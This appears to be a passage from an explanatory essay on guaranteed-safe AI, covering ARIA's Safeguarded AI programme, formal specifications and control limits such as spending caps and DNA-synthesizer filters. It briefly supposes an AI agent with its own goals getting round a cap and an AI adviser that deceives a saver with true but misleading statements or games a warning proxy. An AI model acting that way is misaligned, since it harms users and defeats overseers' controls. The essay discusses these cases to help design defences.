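The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to turn these ideas into working tools through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* program, which Dalrymple led before Nora Ammann took over. The original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

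ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had canceled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it now expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive soon anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann says that £18 million went to building verification tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the program now focuses on making society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity and move on to areas such as energy and transport as the tools improve.

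ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The program ends in late 2027, so it is too early to judge whether these methods work at that scale.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program is already formally defined, so a model of it leaves out far less than a model of a human body does. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing proofs by hand has been too slow for large programs, but AI could write them faster.

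Even software can meet a specification and still allow the harm the specification was meant to prevent. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But a system that meets this specification could still admit a thief who tricked an employee into revealing a password.

Ammann expects AI to find more of the proofs, so people have to audit the specifications and assumptions most carefully. She writes that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, six teams with backgrounds including economics, law and philosophy are studying how to align specifications with society's values. The goal is specifications close to what the people affected would endorse after reflection. This supports the view that safety limits have value judgments built into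 them, because the program treats choosing a specification as a separate problem that better proofs won't solve.

### Laboratories, power grids and spending caps

Advance limits are most plausible where an AI has to act through a narrow channel that people already control. Three such uses might look like this:

| Use | Limit set in advance | Fallback | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesizer | Refuses sequences from listed pathogens | Cancels the order | A dangerous sequence that isn't on the list |
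| Power grid | Keeps frequency and line loads within set ranges | A simpler backup controller takes over | Whether the choice of who loses power first is fair |
| Company payments | Caps the daily total and restricts payees | A clerk reviews the payment | A wasteful payment below the cap |

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens as one of the easier goals. The machine can compare each order with a list, so nobody has to simulate a human body. Biologists would have to decide how close a match must be for the machine to reject an order. A strict setting would block some vaccine research, and a loose one would let a slightly altered virus through. Even a perfect synthesizer would not help if a customer could order the same sequence from a company whose machines lacked the limit.

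People can correct many mistakes in the grid and the payment system. Engineers can restore power after a blackout, and a company can often recover a wrong payment. People can also learn from small failures before they let the AI control more. With a synthesizer, people may not get that chance, which is a good reason to make its limit strict from the start.

These limits restrict what an AI can do through a particular channel, whatever it intends. A spending cap works equally well against a programming error, a fraudulent invoice and an agent with goals of its own, as long as the agent can't change the cap or find another way to pay. Someone other than the agent should therefore control the cap.

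### Harms that depend on meaning

Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone who wants an AI that never lies should run only versions that provably obey that requirement. Stating the requirement is the hard part, because an agent could obey a rule against false statements and still deceive people. Suppose an investment fund lost 60 percent of its value two years ago and gained 40 percent last year, and an adviser tells a saver that the fund "rose 40 percent last year". The statement is true, but it misleads her, because £1,000 invested before the loss would now be worth only £560.

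A stricter rule could require the agent to mention every relevant fact. But which facts are relevant depends on what the user is trying to do, so the agent would need a model of the user's aims. Dalrymple and colleagues find the same difficulty in a rule against harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

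A developer might settle for a proxy, such as requiring a risk warning with every recommendation. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies tend to fail once a system optimizes for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. If a company trained its AI adviser to sell funds and to include a warning with each recommendation, training could favor warnings that customers tend to skip.

A force limit is also a proxy, since it stands for pain and injury. It works because the arm's controller doesn't search for motions that hurt people at 139 newtons. The arm can also meet the limit completely, by staying below 140 newtons. Dalrymple and colleagues want every safety specification to be one that a system can fully meet, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing afterward. An adviser, however, never reaches a point where it has been honest enough.

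Physical and financial limits can still contain some of the damage from deception. If the adviser can move at most £500 a day from the saver's account, that caps her daily losses from its own transfers. But if she believes what it tells her about the fund, she may move the rest of her savings herself.
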